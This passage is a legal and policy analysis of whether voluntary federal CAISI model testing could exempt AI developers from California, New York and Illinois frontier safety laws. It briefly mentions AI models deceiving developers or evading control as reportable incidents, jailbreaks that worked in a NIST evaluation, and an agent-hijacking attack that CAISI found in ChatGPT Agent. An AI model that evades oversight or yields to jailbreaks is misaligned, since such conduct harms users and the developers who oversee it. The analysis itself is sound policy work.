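These differences do not force a developer to break one law to obey another. Suppose a company learned that someone had stolen its model weights and injured people with the model. It could meet every deadline by reporting to all three states within 72 hours, the limit in New York and Illinois. It could also hire an auditor for Illinois without violating anything in California or New York. It would have to pay for extra filings and legal advice, but the heaviest duties fall on companies with large revenues.

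In July 2026, OpenAI urged states to create a national standard by passing similar frontier AI laws. In doing so, it came close to accepting that existing state laws don't contradict one another, because it could not have expected contradictory laws to form a national standard.

The laws could still diverge. New York's regulator might require safety frameworks to include details that California does not require, and auditors in Illinois might interpret "best practices" differently. If California adopted OpenAI's proposed rule on monitoring models during training, it would impose a duty that the other two states do not. Developers could comply with all three laws by following the strictest version of each rule, unless one state required them to publish information that another required them to keep secret.

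The patchwork argument therefore supports coordinating the states' frontier AI laws more than canceling them. Congress could create a single incident report with a 72-hour deadline and leave the states' other requirements alone. California could already accept such a report under SB 53, and New York and Illinois could amend their laws to do the same.

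## Whether a voluntary program can displace state law

A state can choose to accept a federal testing agreement in place of its own requirements. If it refuses, only federal law can override its statute, and a testing agreement is just a contract between a company and an agency. CAISI can agree to protect a developer's secrets, but it cannot prevent California from enforcing SB 53, because California is not a party to the agreement and CAISI has no authority over the state's attorney general.

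Preemption requires an act of Congress or agency rules that Congress has clearly authorized, as Mondaq's *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations Over State* explains. OpenAI conceded in a footnote to its March 2025 offer that an act of Congress was needed.

Congress can pass a statute that lets a contract override state law. It has done so for some terms of the government's contracts with its employees' health insurers. Missouri barred insurers from recovering their costs from an injured patient's legal settlement, but in *Coventry Health Care v. Nevils* (2017) the Supreme Court held that a federal employee's insurer could recover them. The contract overrode Missouri law only because a statute allowed it to, and no statute does the same for CAISI's agreements.

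### What Congress would have to enact

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018) limits how Congress can preempt state law. New Jersey wanted to allow sports gambling and challenged a federal provision that barred states from authorizing it. The provision restricted only state legislatures and gave casinos and gamblers no duties or rights. The Constitution does not let Congress give orders to state legislatures.

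The Court said that a valid preemption clause must use a power that the Constitution gives Congress and must be "best read as one that regulates private actors". An AI law could probably meet the first condition easily, because Congress can regulate interstate commerce and developers sell their models nationwide. It could meet the second by imposing restrictions on developers or giving them rights.

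The exact wording of a preemption provision matters less than its effect on private parties. The Airline Deregulation Act provides that no state may enforce a law "relating to rates, routes, or services" of an airline. The Supreme Court interpreted this as giving airlines a federal right to operate under federal constraints alone, even though it is phrased like an order to the states.

Relief for developers that join a testing program could take the same form. For example, Congress could give any developer with a current CAISI certificate a right not to pay state penalties for failing to publish a frontier safety framework. If California sued such a developer for a penalty, the developer could show the court its certificate and ask for dismissal. But Congress could not make California officials run the program. The Supreme Court has struck down a law that required state and local police to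 run federal background checks on gun buyers.

Some commentators think Congress also has to regulate an industry before it can preempt state law. They can cite the Court's statement in *Murphy* that every form of preemption rests on a federal law that "regulates the conduct of private actors". Jared Riggs, a Yale law student, disagrees in *Moratoria After Murphy*. He points out that the Court treats a federal right as sufficient in the same opinion, and that it has never struck down an express preemption clause because the accompanying federal rules were too weak.

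Riggs also compares preemption with the "dormant" commerce clause, a doctrine that lets courts strike down state laws that burden interstate commerce too heavily, even if Congress has passed nothing on the subject. The Supreme Court used it to strike down an Illinois law that required a particular kind of mudflap on trucks. Riggs argues that if courts can remove a state law without replacing it with a federal one, Congress can too.

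Riggs is probably right. The airline law supports him, since Congress passed it to remove federal rules and stop states from replacing them. It is not conclusive, because airlines still had some federal obligations. But if he is right, Congress could give developers relief from state law in exchange for even a very light test. Riggs himself thinks broad preemption without a federal standard would be a bad idea. Courts probably would not block a bad bargain of this kind, so Congress would have to write the conditions for relief into the statute.

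### A federal decision not to regulate

In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002; text on FindLaw), the Supreme Court rejected an argument similar to one a developer might make against state mandates. The developer would argue that federal officials settled the matter by choosing voluntary testing, and that state mandates interfere with that choice.

Jeanne Sprietsma died in 1995 after she fell from a ski boat and its propeller struck her. Her husband sued the motor's manufacturer, partly because the motor had no propeller guard. The Coast Guard had decided in 1990, after an 18-month study, not to require guards. The Illinois Supreme Court held that this decision barred the lawsuit.

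The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. It found that the Coast Guard had left the law on propeller guards as it was before the study. Officials had concluded that the accident data did not justify a federal rule, and they doubted that one type of guard would suit every boat. They had not decided to bar states from requiring guards. The manufacturer also argued that rules needed to be uniform, much as AI developers do. The Court agreed that uniformity was important to the industry but held that it did not justify taking away accident victims' claims.

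By the same reasoning, the federal government's decision to make CAISI testing voluntary does not stop California from requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. The result could be different if an agency with the necessary authority had deliberately left developers a choice, as car safety regulators did for carmakers in *Geier*, the airbag case. CAISI has no authority to make a comparable decision about state AI laws.

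*Sprietsma* gives state statutes less protection from preemption than it gives lawsuits. The federal boating law expressly preempts state safety regulations that are not identical to federal ones, and the Court accepted that this clause might leave states no room to make their own. A similar clause in a federal AI law could preempt SB 53 while leaving injured people their right to sue.

### Whether a CAISI evaluation resembles FDA approval

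Medical devices offer a closer comparison because a federal agency examines the product. A 1976 law bars states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" federal requirements. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets higher-risk devices onto the market by two main routes, and the Supreme Court has treated the two routes differently.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) concerned a pacemaker part that the FDA had cleared in 1982 as "substantially equivalent" to older devices. These reviews averaged 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for full approval. The FDA warned Medtronic that the clearance did "not in any way denote official FDA approval". Lora Lohr received one of the company's pacemakers in 1987. It failed three years later, and she needed emergency surgery. The Court let her suit proceed because the FDA had only compared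 the part with older ones, had never formally reviewed its safety, and had not required any particular design.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) reached the opposite result for a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery. The FDA had given the catheter full premarket approval, which required it to find a "reasonable assurance" that the catheter was safe and effective. Medtronic then had to make the catheter almost exactly as approved and get permission for any change that affected safety. The Court held 8–1 that these were federal requirements specific to the catheter, so Riegel could not use New York law to demand a safer design or different warnings.

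| | Clearance as equivalent | Premarket approval | Voluntary CAISI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is it similar to an older device? | Is it safe and effective? | Does the model have certain dangerous capabilities? |
| Needed before sale? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Binding terms on the design | None specific to the device | The device must match the approved design | None |
| State lawsuits over the design | Survived in *Lohr* | Barred in *Riegel* | No preemption clause applies |

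A CAISI evaluation resembles premarket approval in what it examines, since CAISI can test directly whether a model would help someone make a weapon. But its legal effect is even weaker than that of the clearance in *Lohr*. Medtronic needed the clearance to sell its pacemaker part, whereas a developer can release a model that CAISI has not tested. CAISI also does not certify that a model is safe, and a developer can retrain the model after the test without asking permission.

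If Congress copied the medical device clause for AI, voluntary testing would give developers little or no relief, because it would create no federal requirement that a state law could differ from. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint would make testing mandatory but let developers ignore CAISI's recommendations, so it would not set binding requirements for a model's design either. But its rules on audits and incident reports would be federal requirements, and could displace state rules on those subjects. Under a clause like this, developers would get more relief as their federal duties increased.

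The comparison is limited because both cases interpret one statute. Congress could write a different statute for AI, under which signing an agreement would be enough to displace state law. The distinction between clearance and approval would then not help the states.

The cases also concerned preemption of lawsuits, whereas the frontier AI laws are statutes, which may be easier to preempt. In separate opinions in *Riegel*, Justices John Paul Stevens and Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that Congress had passed the device clause in response to state regulatory systems. One of these was a 1970 California law that required premarket approval of medical devices. A similar clause today could preempt SB 53 even if it left negligence suits alone.

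Courts may also be less inclined now to read preemption clauses in the states' favor. In *Lohr* (1996), the Court relied partly on a presumption that Congress does not lightly displace state laws on health and safety. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), it declined to apply such a presumption to an express preemption clause. A vaguely worded preemption clause in an AI statute might therefore displace more state law today than it would have in 1996.

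### What the president and agencies can do alone

President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws cannot grant relief from those laws in exchange for voluntary testing. Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the order "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws". An executive order can tell federal officials to challenge a state law, but the law stays in force unless a court blocks it. Public Citizen notes that the order also leaves each agency's powers under existing statutes unchanged.

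Those powers are poorly suited to preempting frontier AI laws. According to legal experts cited in Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025), Congress has not given the Federal Trade Commission authority to preempt state AI laws through its ban on deceptive practices. The Federal Communications Commission mainly regulates telecommunications, and according to Mondaq, any AI reporting standard it adopted would need a clear connection to communications services.

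Congress can give an agency a large role in preemption. The 1976 device law, for example, lets the FDA exempt state requirements from preemption, and by the time of *Lohr* the agency had granted 22 exemptions, all for state rules on selling hearing aids. Congress could let the Commerce Department decide which state duties federal testing should displace. Without such a law, even a formal CAISI notice declaring tested developers exempt from SB 53 would not bind California.

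Federal officials can also sue states under the dormant commerce clause. Supporters of this approach rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets courts strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Bullock thinks such a challenge to the frontier safety laws would probably fail. In *Pike*, Arizona had required cantaloupes grown there to be packed in the state, which protected its growers' interests but had nothing to do with safety. The Court indicated in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) that state laws are generally valid under this doctrine if they do not deliberately favor local businesses.

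Lawsuits are also slow. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that each case can challenge only one law at a time, and it welcomed the administration's turn to Congress. More fundamentally, a lawsuit could not make relief from state law conditional on testing. If a court struck down SB 53 as unconstitutional, all developers would be free of it, including those that refused federal tests.

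### Two developers under different laws

Relief that depends on opting in would subject competitors to different rules. Suppose two companies release equally capable models in California, but only one has joined the federal program. The other would have to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, while the participant could keep its framework private. Californians would know less about the participant's model, even if both models posed the same risk.

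Congress could probably exempt only companies that accept testing from state AI laws without violating the Constitution. Courts usually let Congress treat businesses differently if it has a rational reason, and encouraging safety tests would probably count as one. Riggs considers a similar problem with a moratorium on new state laws. If California banned students from using AI to write essays before the moratorium and Montana tried to ban it afterward, only California's ban would be enforceable. Riggs thinks this would be valid because Congress can give people a right to be free of certain laws without giving everyone the same freedom to act. On that reasoning, Congress could also limit the right to companies that accept testing.

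Existing law allows some differences of this kind. Banks, for instance, can choose between state and national charters. Similarly, someone injured by a device the FDA cleared may be able to sue when someone injured by a device it approved cannot. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices as equivalent to older ones and gave premarket approval to only 32, according to *Riegel*. But those 32 devices had been through a much more demanding review. A developer that signed an undemanding testing agreement would get special treatment without having shown that its model was safer.

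In an opt-in law, Congress would also have to decide which state duties apply to a developer that leaves the program. Suppose a developer joined in January, discovered in May that someone had stolen its model weights and injured people with the model, and left before California's 15-day reporting deadline. Congress would have to decide whether the company still owed California a report. It could tie protection to the date of the incident or end it when the company left. If protection ended when the company left, Congress would also have to decide how soon the company had to publish a safety framework.

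Another question is whether protection belongs to the company or the model. If it followed the model, a start-up could retrain a tested model in a way that weakened its safeguards and still be protected by the test of the earlier version. If it stayed with the original developer, a start-up that retrained the model might have to follow state rules that did not apply to the developer.

State officials would need a public register showing which companies and models were protected, and when. Companies would need a way to appeal if CAISI refused to test their models or ended an agreement. Otherwise, a company could lose its exemption just because CAISI lacked the staff to examine its model. The register and appeals process would make the program more like a licensing system, even though joining would remain voluntary.

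An opt-in program also weakens the argument for a single national standard, because state officials would have to check whether each developer had joined before enforcing their rules. Giving all developers the same federal duties would avoid this problem, but the exemption would then no longer reward volunteering.

### Relief from duties and relief from lawsuits

Congress can block either state safety duties or damages suits without blocking the other. The wording of a preemption clause can decide whether lawsuits survive. In *Riegel*, the Court held that state "requirements" normally include the duties that courts enforce through negligence suits. In *Sprietsma*, it held that "a law or regulation" did not include those duties, partly because the boating statute said that complying with federal rules did not free anyone from liability. OpenAI's original offer included "liability protections"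 but did not define them, which left open whether damages suits would survive.

In *Riegel*, Justice Antonin Scalia gave a strong argument for limiting lawsuits. A jury sees the person a medical device injured but not the patients it helped, so the jury may demand a design that is safer but less effective. The FDA weighs both the harms and the benefits before it approves the device. An AI developer could similarly argue that a jury would focus on one disaster and overlook the model's benefits in medicine or science.

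But this argument depends on an expert agency having weighed the product's risks and benefits and approved it. CAISI tests models for particular dangers and does not decide whether their benefits justify the risk. In her dissent, Ginsburg quoted a former FDA chief counsel who had argued that lawsuits provide a separate layer of protection because even thorough reviews miss problems. She also noted that the device law gave injured patients no federal compensation in place of the suits it barred.

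The device cases suggest a compromise. States can still let people sue over violations of federal device rules, because such suits do not add new requirements. Congress could similarly protect AI developers from most lawsuits but let injured people recover damages when a developer broke a federal safety rule. That would work only if the testing program had binding rules. If participants merely had to give CAISI access to their models, an injured person could rarely point to a federal safety rule that the developer had broken.

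## What federal tests cover and what state laws require

Federal tests and state frontier laws deal with many of the same dangers, but CAISI examines what a model can do, while the state laws govern what its developer publishes, promises and reports. Exempting tested developers from those laws could therefore remove protections that testing doesn't provide.

### Frameworks and model reports

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their wording. All three define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

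- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The central requirement of *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) is that large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capabilities that would make a model too risky without further safeguards, the company's use of outside evaluators, its security for unreleased model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The state does not set the danger thresholds or choose the safeguards.

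The duty to follow the framework makes a company's promises enforceable. For example, a developer might promise in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model. If it skips the test for one model, California's attorney general can seek a penalty, even if the model turns out to be harmless. A developer that never made the promise can skip the same test without penalty.

New York's wording is a little stricter. California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's regulator might use the stricter wording to challenge a vague framework.

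Every frontier developer, large or small, must also publish a report when it releases a new model. Every report covers matters such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and how much outside evaluators took part. If CAISI tested a model, the developer would probably have to mention it in this part of the report, so the public can learn through state law about federal tests that would otherwise stay private.

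Every three months, large developers normally send state officials a summary of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries can cover unreleased models. Developers can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from published documents, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

### Incident reports

The three laws recognize four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is theft of model weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or bodily injury. The second is loss of control of a model with the same result. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

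Developers report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York's 72-hour reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The reports are exempt from public records laws, so the public will mostly see anonymized yearly summaries. California's first summary is due on January 1, 2027.

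The injury condition has already left a serious gap in SB 53, which did not cover the Hugging Face hack. The law's author, Scott Wiener, called this omission a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that the draft Great American AI Act would have required reports even when nobody was harmed, but the draft left out the category of deceptive models.

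### Audits, staff protections and penalties

Only Illinois requires audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the auditor's pay depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

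The auditor checks whether the developer substantially complied with the law, including by following its own framework, but does not have to judge whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the requirement disappeared after months of negotiations "featuring heavy industry influence".

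California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling officials or managers about a violation of the frontier law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

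SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed the same danger would not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law would still protect them for reporting a violation of SB 53. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traced the limited eligibility to late amendments.

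Attorneys general enforce the frontier laws. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face them.

Illinois's whistleblower rules take effect on January 1, 2027, a year before its framework and audit requirements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

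### Room for federal rules in the state laws

New York and Illinois followed California in letting officials accept an equivalent or stricter federal standard for incident reports, though New York would still require copies of the reports. In Illinois, a developer could count as complying with the whole act to the extent that it met a qualifying federal standard. To qualify, the standard would also have to require independent audits and address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the state's. As in California, a voluntary testing agreement would not qualify.

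SB 53 yields to an agreement only to the extent that the law "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a CAISI agreement barred a company from revealing the results of a classified test, the company could probably leave those results out of its model report, but it would still have to publish the rest of the report and its framework. A much broader agreement to keep all of a company's safety documents secret could turn this clause into a loophole.

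### What CAISI tests

In a June 2025 statement, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These are also among the main dangers the state laws address, though the states put more emphasis on models that evade human control.

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, ran such a test on OpenAI's o1 model, and NIST published the results in December 2024. The institute and its British counterpart had access to the model before release. The American evaluators gave it 40 publicly available cybersecurity challenges, in which a model typically has to exploit a weakness in software to recover a hidden string of text. o1 solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best of the earlier OpenAI and Anthropic models given the same challenges. It also solved three cryptography challenges that no other model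 had solved.

The evaluators also tested o1's biological capabilities and its ability to develop software and AI. They called their findings preliminary and did not certify the model as safe. There was no pass mark, so the results mainly showed how much more capable o1 was than earlier models. Models have improved greatly since then, so the scores are now only of historical interest.

A month earlier, NIST had published a more worrying result in an evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American evaluators tried publicly known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to ignore its restrictions, and most of them worked. The evaluators noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other models. Anthropic had released the upgraded Sonnet about four weeks before NIST published the findings.

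Because testing was voluntary, Anthropic did not have to wait for the findings or act on them. No statute requires CAISI to publish its evaluations, so people outside the government and the company may never learn of a bad result.

### Comparing the two

| | Voluntary CAISI testing | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Mainly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons | Catastrophic harm from weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or crimes, and loss of control |
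| Public disclosure | None required | Safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions; audit reports in Illinois from 2028 |
| Duty to act on findings | None | Large developers must follow their own frameworks |
| Incident reporting | None required | Within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| Enforcement | None; a developer can stop participating | Penalties of up to $1 million in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |
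| Protection of staff | None | Protection from retaliation in California and Illinois, mainly for safety staff |

The state laws are weakest on what a developer must do about a dangerous model. None of the three bans releasing one, and a developer could in principle publish a framework that allows it. But if a developer promises in its framework to delay a model that fails a biological test, state law makes that promise binding.

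### A tested model whose weights are stolen

A fictional developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue illustrates the difference. On January 11, 2027, CAISI finishes testing the company's new model and finds that the model cannot take over a practice corporate network. On March 15, the company discovers that someone has stolen the model's weights, though nobody has been hurt.

The good test result does not protect against the theft, because CAISI tested the model's ability to break into other systems and did not inspect the company's own security. The result still gives officials some idea of what the thief can do with the model, especially if CAISI also tested a version without refusals, since a thief who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

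All three states' incident rules should apply by then, but none requires the company to report the theft. The theft has not caused death or injury, so it is not yet a critical safety incident. The 24-hour deadline for emergencies does not apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents.

The company still has to follow its framework. If it had promised that two employees would approve every transfer of the weights but let one approve transfers alone, California or New York could seek a penalty. A security employee who reasonably believed that the theft had created a substantial danger of catastrophe could also warn California's attorney general, and the company could not lawfully retaliate.

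On April 12, the thief uses a retrained version of the model to shut down a hospital's computers. A patient suffers an injury because of delayed treatment, and the company learns the same morning that its model was involved. The theft has now arguably resulted in bodily injury, so the company has to make several reports:

- by April 13, to the police or another suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
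- by April 15, to New York's financial services department and to Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general;
- by April 27, to California's Office of Emergency Services.

The company might not learn so quickly that the thief had used its model. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require incident reports but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. The hospital might not think to look for a stolen model, because nobody had to report the theft in March.

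If Congress had enacted OpenAI's March 2025 offer and the company had joined the program, the January test would have gone ahead unchanged. After the theft, the company could have asked the government for help through the proposed "front door" and might have received classified information about the thief. The company might well have reported the hospital attack voluntarily.

But the offer included no duty to report incidents. If the relief covered all state rules on frontier model security, the company would not have had to make the April reports to New York, Illinois and California. States could not have penalized it for breaking its framework, and its safety staff would probably have lost their special protection. General whistleblower laws would still have protected employees who reported illegal conduct, but hiding the theft might no longer have been illegal. The injured patient might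 have been able to sue under general state law, depending on what OpenAI meant by "liability protections".

Current state law would therefore not require the company to report the theft in March, but it would require reports in April. Under the offer, reporting would have been voluntary in both months. A better federal bargain could close the gap in state law by requiring developers to report any theft of frontier model weights, even if no one is injured.

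### What testing finds that documents miss

Defenders of the exchange can reply that a test may reveal a danger the developer does not know about, which no disclosure law can do. The best public example is CAISI's 2025 work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. An attacker could combine them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to take remote control of the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

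A safety framework would not have revealed this problem, and an Illinois audit might not have either, since auditors check compliance and are not required to try to break the product. State officials who read a model report can see that a developer ran a test, but they may not be able to tell whether the test was any good. CAISI can run its own test and compare the results.

But CAISI could have found the same vulnerabilities if OpenAI had also been subject to SB 53. The argument supports waiving the state duties only if they are so burdensome that they discourage developers from taking part in testing or divert their safety staff from more useful work.

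The state laws also help officials learn about dangers that testing misses. CAISI examines a model for a limited time, often before most people have used it. If a danger appears six months later, incident reports and whistleblowers can still alert officials.

### How informative the state disclosures are

The case for keeping the state duties depends partly on how useful the documents they produce are. The quality of these documents varies, as xAI's "barebones" framework shows. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, treats the right level of detail as a choice that California still has to make. It also recommends that the state strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

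Their report describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to write detailed rules with confidence. Developers design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies check their claims. On this view, CAISI could do some of the checking that California cannot yet do. But replacing SB 53 with CAISI testing would remove many of the public claims to be checked.

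The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The support is notable because the institute is a conservative think tank, and conservatives usually complain that state AI laws hold back innovation.

Even imperfect public documents let outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. The group could make this accusation, right or wrong, because the framework was public, and California could investigate because state law required OpenAI to follow it. A confidential CAISI evaluation would not have given the group anything to compare with the company's conduct.

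### What compliance costs

Public evidence on the cost of complying with the frontier laws is indirect, but most of it suggests the cost is modest for large developers. The California and New York legislatures both found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also reports signs of an emerging consensus on regulation built around such frameworks. For a company that already writes one, the extra cost comes mainly from legal review, incident reporting and proving that it followed its own rules.

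Several provisions limit the burden of these state laws. A developer can put its model report in the system card, the technical document that companies usually publish with a new model. The report is due when the model comes out, so the developer does not have to wait for a state's approval. Voluntary federal testing could delay a release more than the state laws do, since Trump's June 2026 order allows for up to 30 days of early access.

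New York also amended the RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law, so a company can now use much of the same work to comply with both. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* said the change could make it easier for large developers to comply in several states. One amendment defined large developers by revenue instead of computing power.

If compliance with all three laws required 20 full-time employees at $300,000 a year each, it would cost $6 million a year. That is 1.2% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold and 0.01% for a company with $60 billion in revenue. The actual cost could be higher, particularly once Illinois's audits begin. New York and Illinois will also charge large developers for the cost of running the states' programs.

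A burden of this size would hardly justify giving up the incident reports and enforceable promises that the state laws provide. A developer that disagrees could publish what it has spent complying with SB 53, which most of the largest companies have had to follow for nearly a year. Those figures would also help Congress decide which state duties to replace with a single federal one.

The cost could rise as states add new duties. On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered California agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two months later, the state announced its next steps toward "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). If California begins to require particular tests or safeguards, developers will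 have a better argument that state and federal officials are making them do the same work twice. Accepting a CAISI test in place of an equivalent state test would solve that problem while still requiring the developer to report a theft and follow its framework.

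## Whether relief is needed to obtain access to models

Giving up some duties under state law might still be worthwhile if it let federal evaluators examine models they would not otherwise see. Chris Lehane made this argument for OpenAI's 2025 offer when he called relief from state law "part of the incentive" for companies to take part. The argument holds only if developers would share less without that relief.

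### When relief changes a developer's decision

Joining a testing program has drawbacks, C, for a developer. Its engineers spend time helping evaluators, its release may be delayed, and officials may find something embarrassing. Joining also has benefits, V, that do not depend on state law. For example, evaluators may find a weakness before criminals do, and a good relationship with officials may help the company win contracts. Relief from state law adds a benefit, R, equal to what the developer saves by not having to comply. A developer that weighs only these things joins if V + R is greater than C.

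The table applies this rule to three imaginary developers. All the figures are invented, in millions of dollars a year.

| Developer | V | R | C | Without relief | With relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 12 | 6 | 8 | Joins and gains 4 | Joins and gains 10 |
| Reluctant | 5 | 6 | 8 | Stays out, because it would lose 3 | Joins and gains 3 |
| Opposed | 1 | 6 | 8 | Stays out, because it would lose 7 | Stays out, because it would lose 1 |

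Relief saves the willing developer $6 million but adds no testing, because that developer would have joined anyway. The reluctant developer joins only because of the relief. If four of a country's five developers are willing and one is reluctant, relief exempts all five from state AI laws to add one to the program.

Relief therefore changes the decision only when C exceeds V by less than R. For a large company, that range may be narrow. Complying with state law might cost it several million dollars a year, while delaying a major model by a few weeks could cost far more. R would be larger if relief also covered lawsuits for damages or stricter future state laws, as OpenAI's offer could have. But the public would then give up more for each developer that joined.

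### Relief for signing and relief for access

Developers also decide how much access to give. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer can choose between a light test and a thorough one. In the light test, CAISI queries the finished model for a week, which costs the developer $3 million and brings it $4 million in benefits. In the thorough test, the developer provides a version without safeguards a month before release and lends engineers to help, which costs $8 million and brings $7 million in benefits. Without relief, the developer would gain $1 million from the light test and lose $1 million on the thorough one, so it would choose the light test.

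Now suppose that signing any testing agreement earns $6 million in relief. The developer gains $7 million with the light test and $5 million with the thorough one. It still chooses the light test, because relief adds the same amount to both options. If only the thorough test earned relief, the developer would choose that test, gaining $5 million instead of the $1 million it would gain from the light one.

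Under OpenAI's March 2025 offer and August 2025 letter, developers would have received relief from state AI laws for signing a testing agreement. The Illinois liability bill set some minimum terms for an agreement but did not specify how early or how complete the access to models had to be.

Relief could even weaken a developer's reasons for allowing a thorough test. State laws require large developers to publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. A company that wants to look responsible has more reason to invite a serious evaluation if it must later disclose the evaluators' role. Exempting the company from that disclosure would remove this incentive.

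### Agreements signed without relief

On August 29, 2024, the government announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed memoranda of understanding with the U.S. AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute would also work with the companies on research and suggest safety improvements. The announcement did not mention legal relief. No state had a frontier safety law in force at the time, so there was little state regulation to offer relief from.

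Elon Musk's xAI had an agreement with the federal AI safety institute by March 2025, even though Musk's government cost-cutting campaign was threatening the institute's future, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025).

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements allow testing in classified environments. Developers "frequently" gave evaluators models with reduced or removed safeguards, which suggests that evaluators often had more access than ordinary customers.

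By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. The total also includes assessments made after release, and CAISI did not break it down by company or say how long each test lasted. The total is evidence that developers have repeatedly supplied models, but it does not indicate how thorough the tests were.

The 2026 agreements are better evidence than the 2024 ones because California's SB 53 had by then been in force for four months. Large developers were already subject to the duties OpenAI had wanted relief from, and they still expanded their work with CAISI. In the model's terms, V was already greater than C for at least five leading developers.

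The record shows that developers did not need relief before they signed, but their motives are harder to know. Hope of relief may have influenced some of them, since the administration supported preemption throughout this period and a company that wanted it had reason to stay on good terms with federal officials.

Anthropic let the UK's AI Security Institute test the safeguards on its model Fable 5 before launch, even though a British body cannot give a company relief from California law.

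### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, created a second route to early access, focused on cyberattacks (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order gave officials 60 days to design a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses those measurements to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

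A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that definition. The developer can then give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. They might include companies that run critical infrastructure and want to fix their software before attackers can use the model. The 30 days end when those partners get the model, which may be before the public release.

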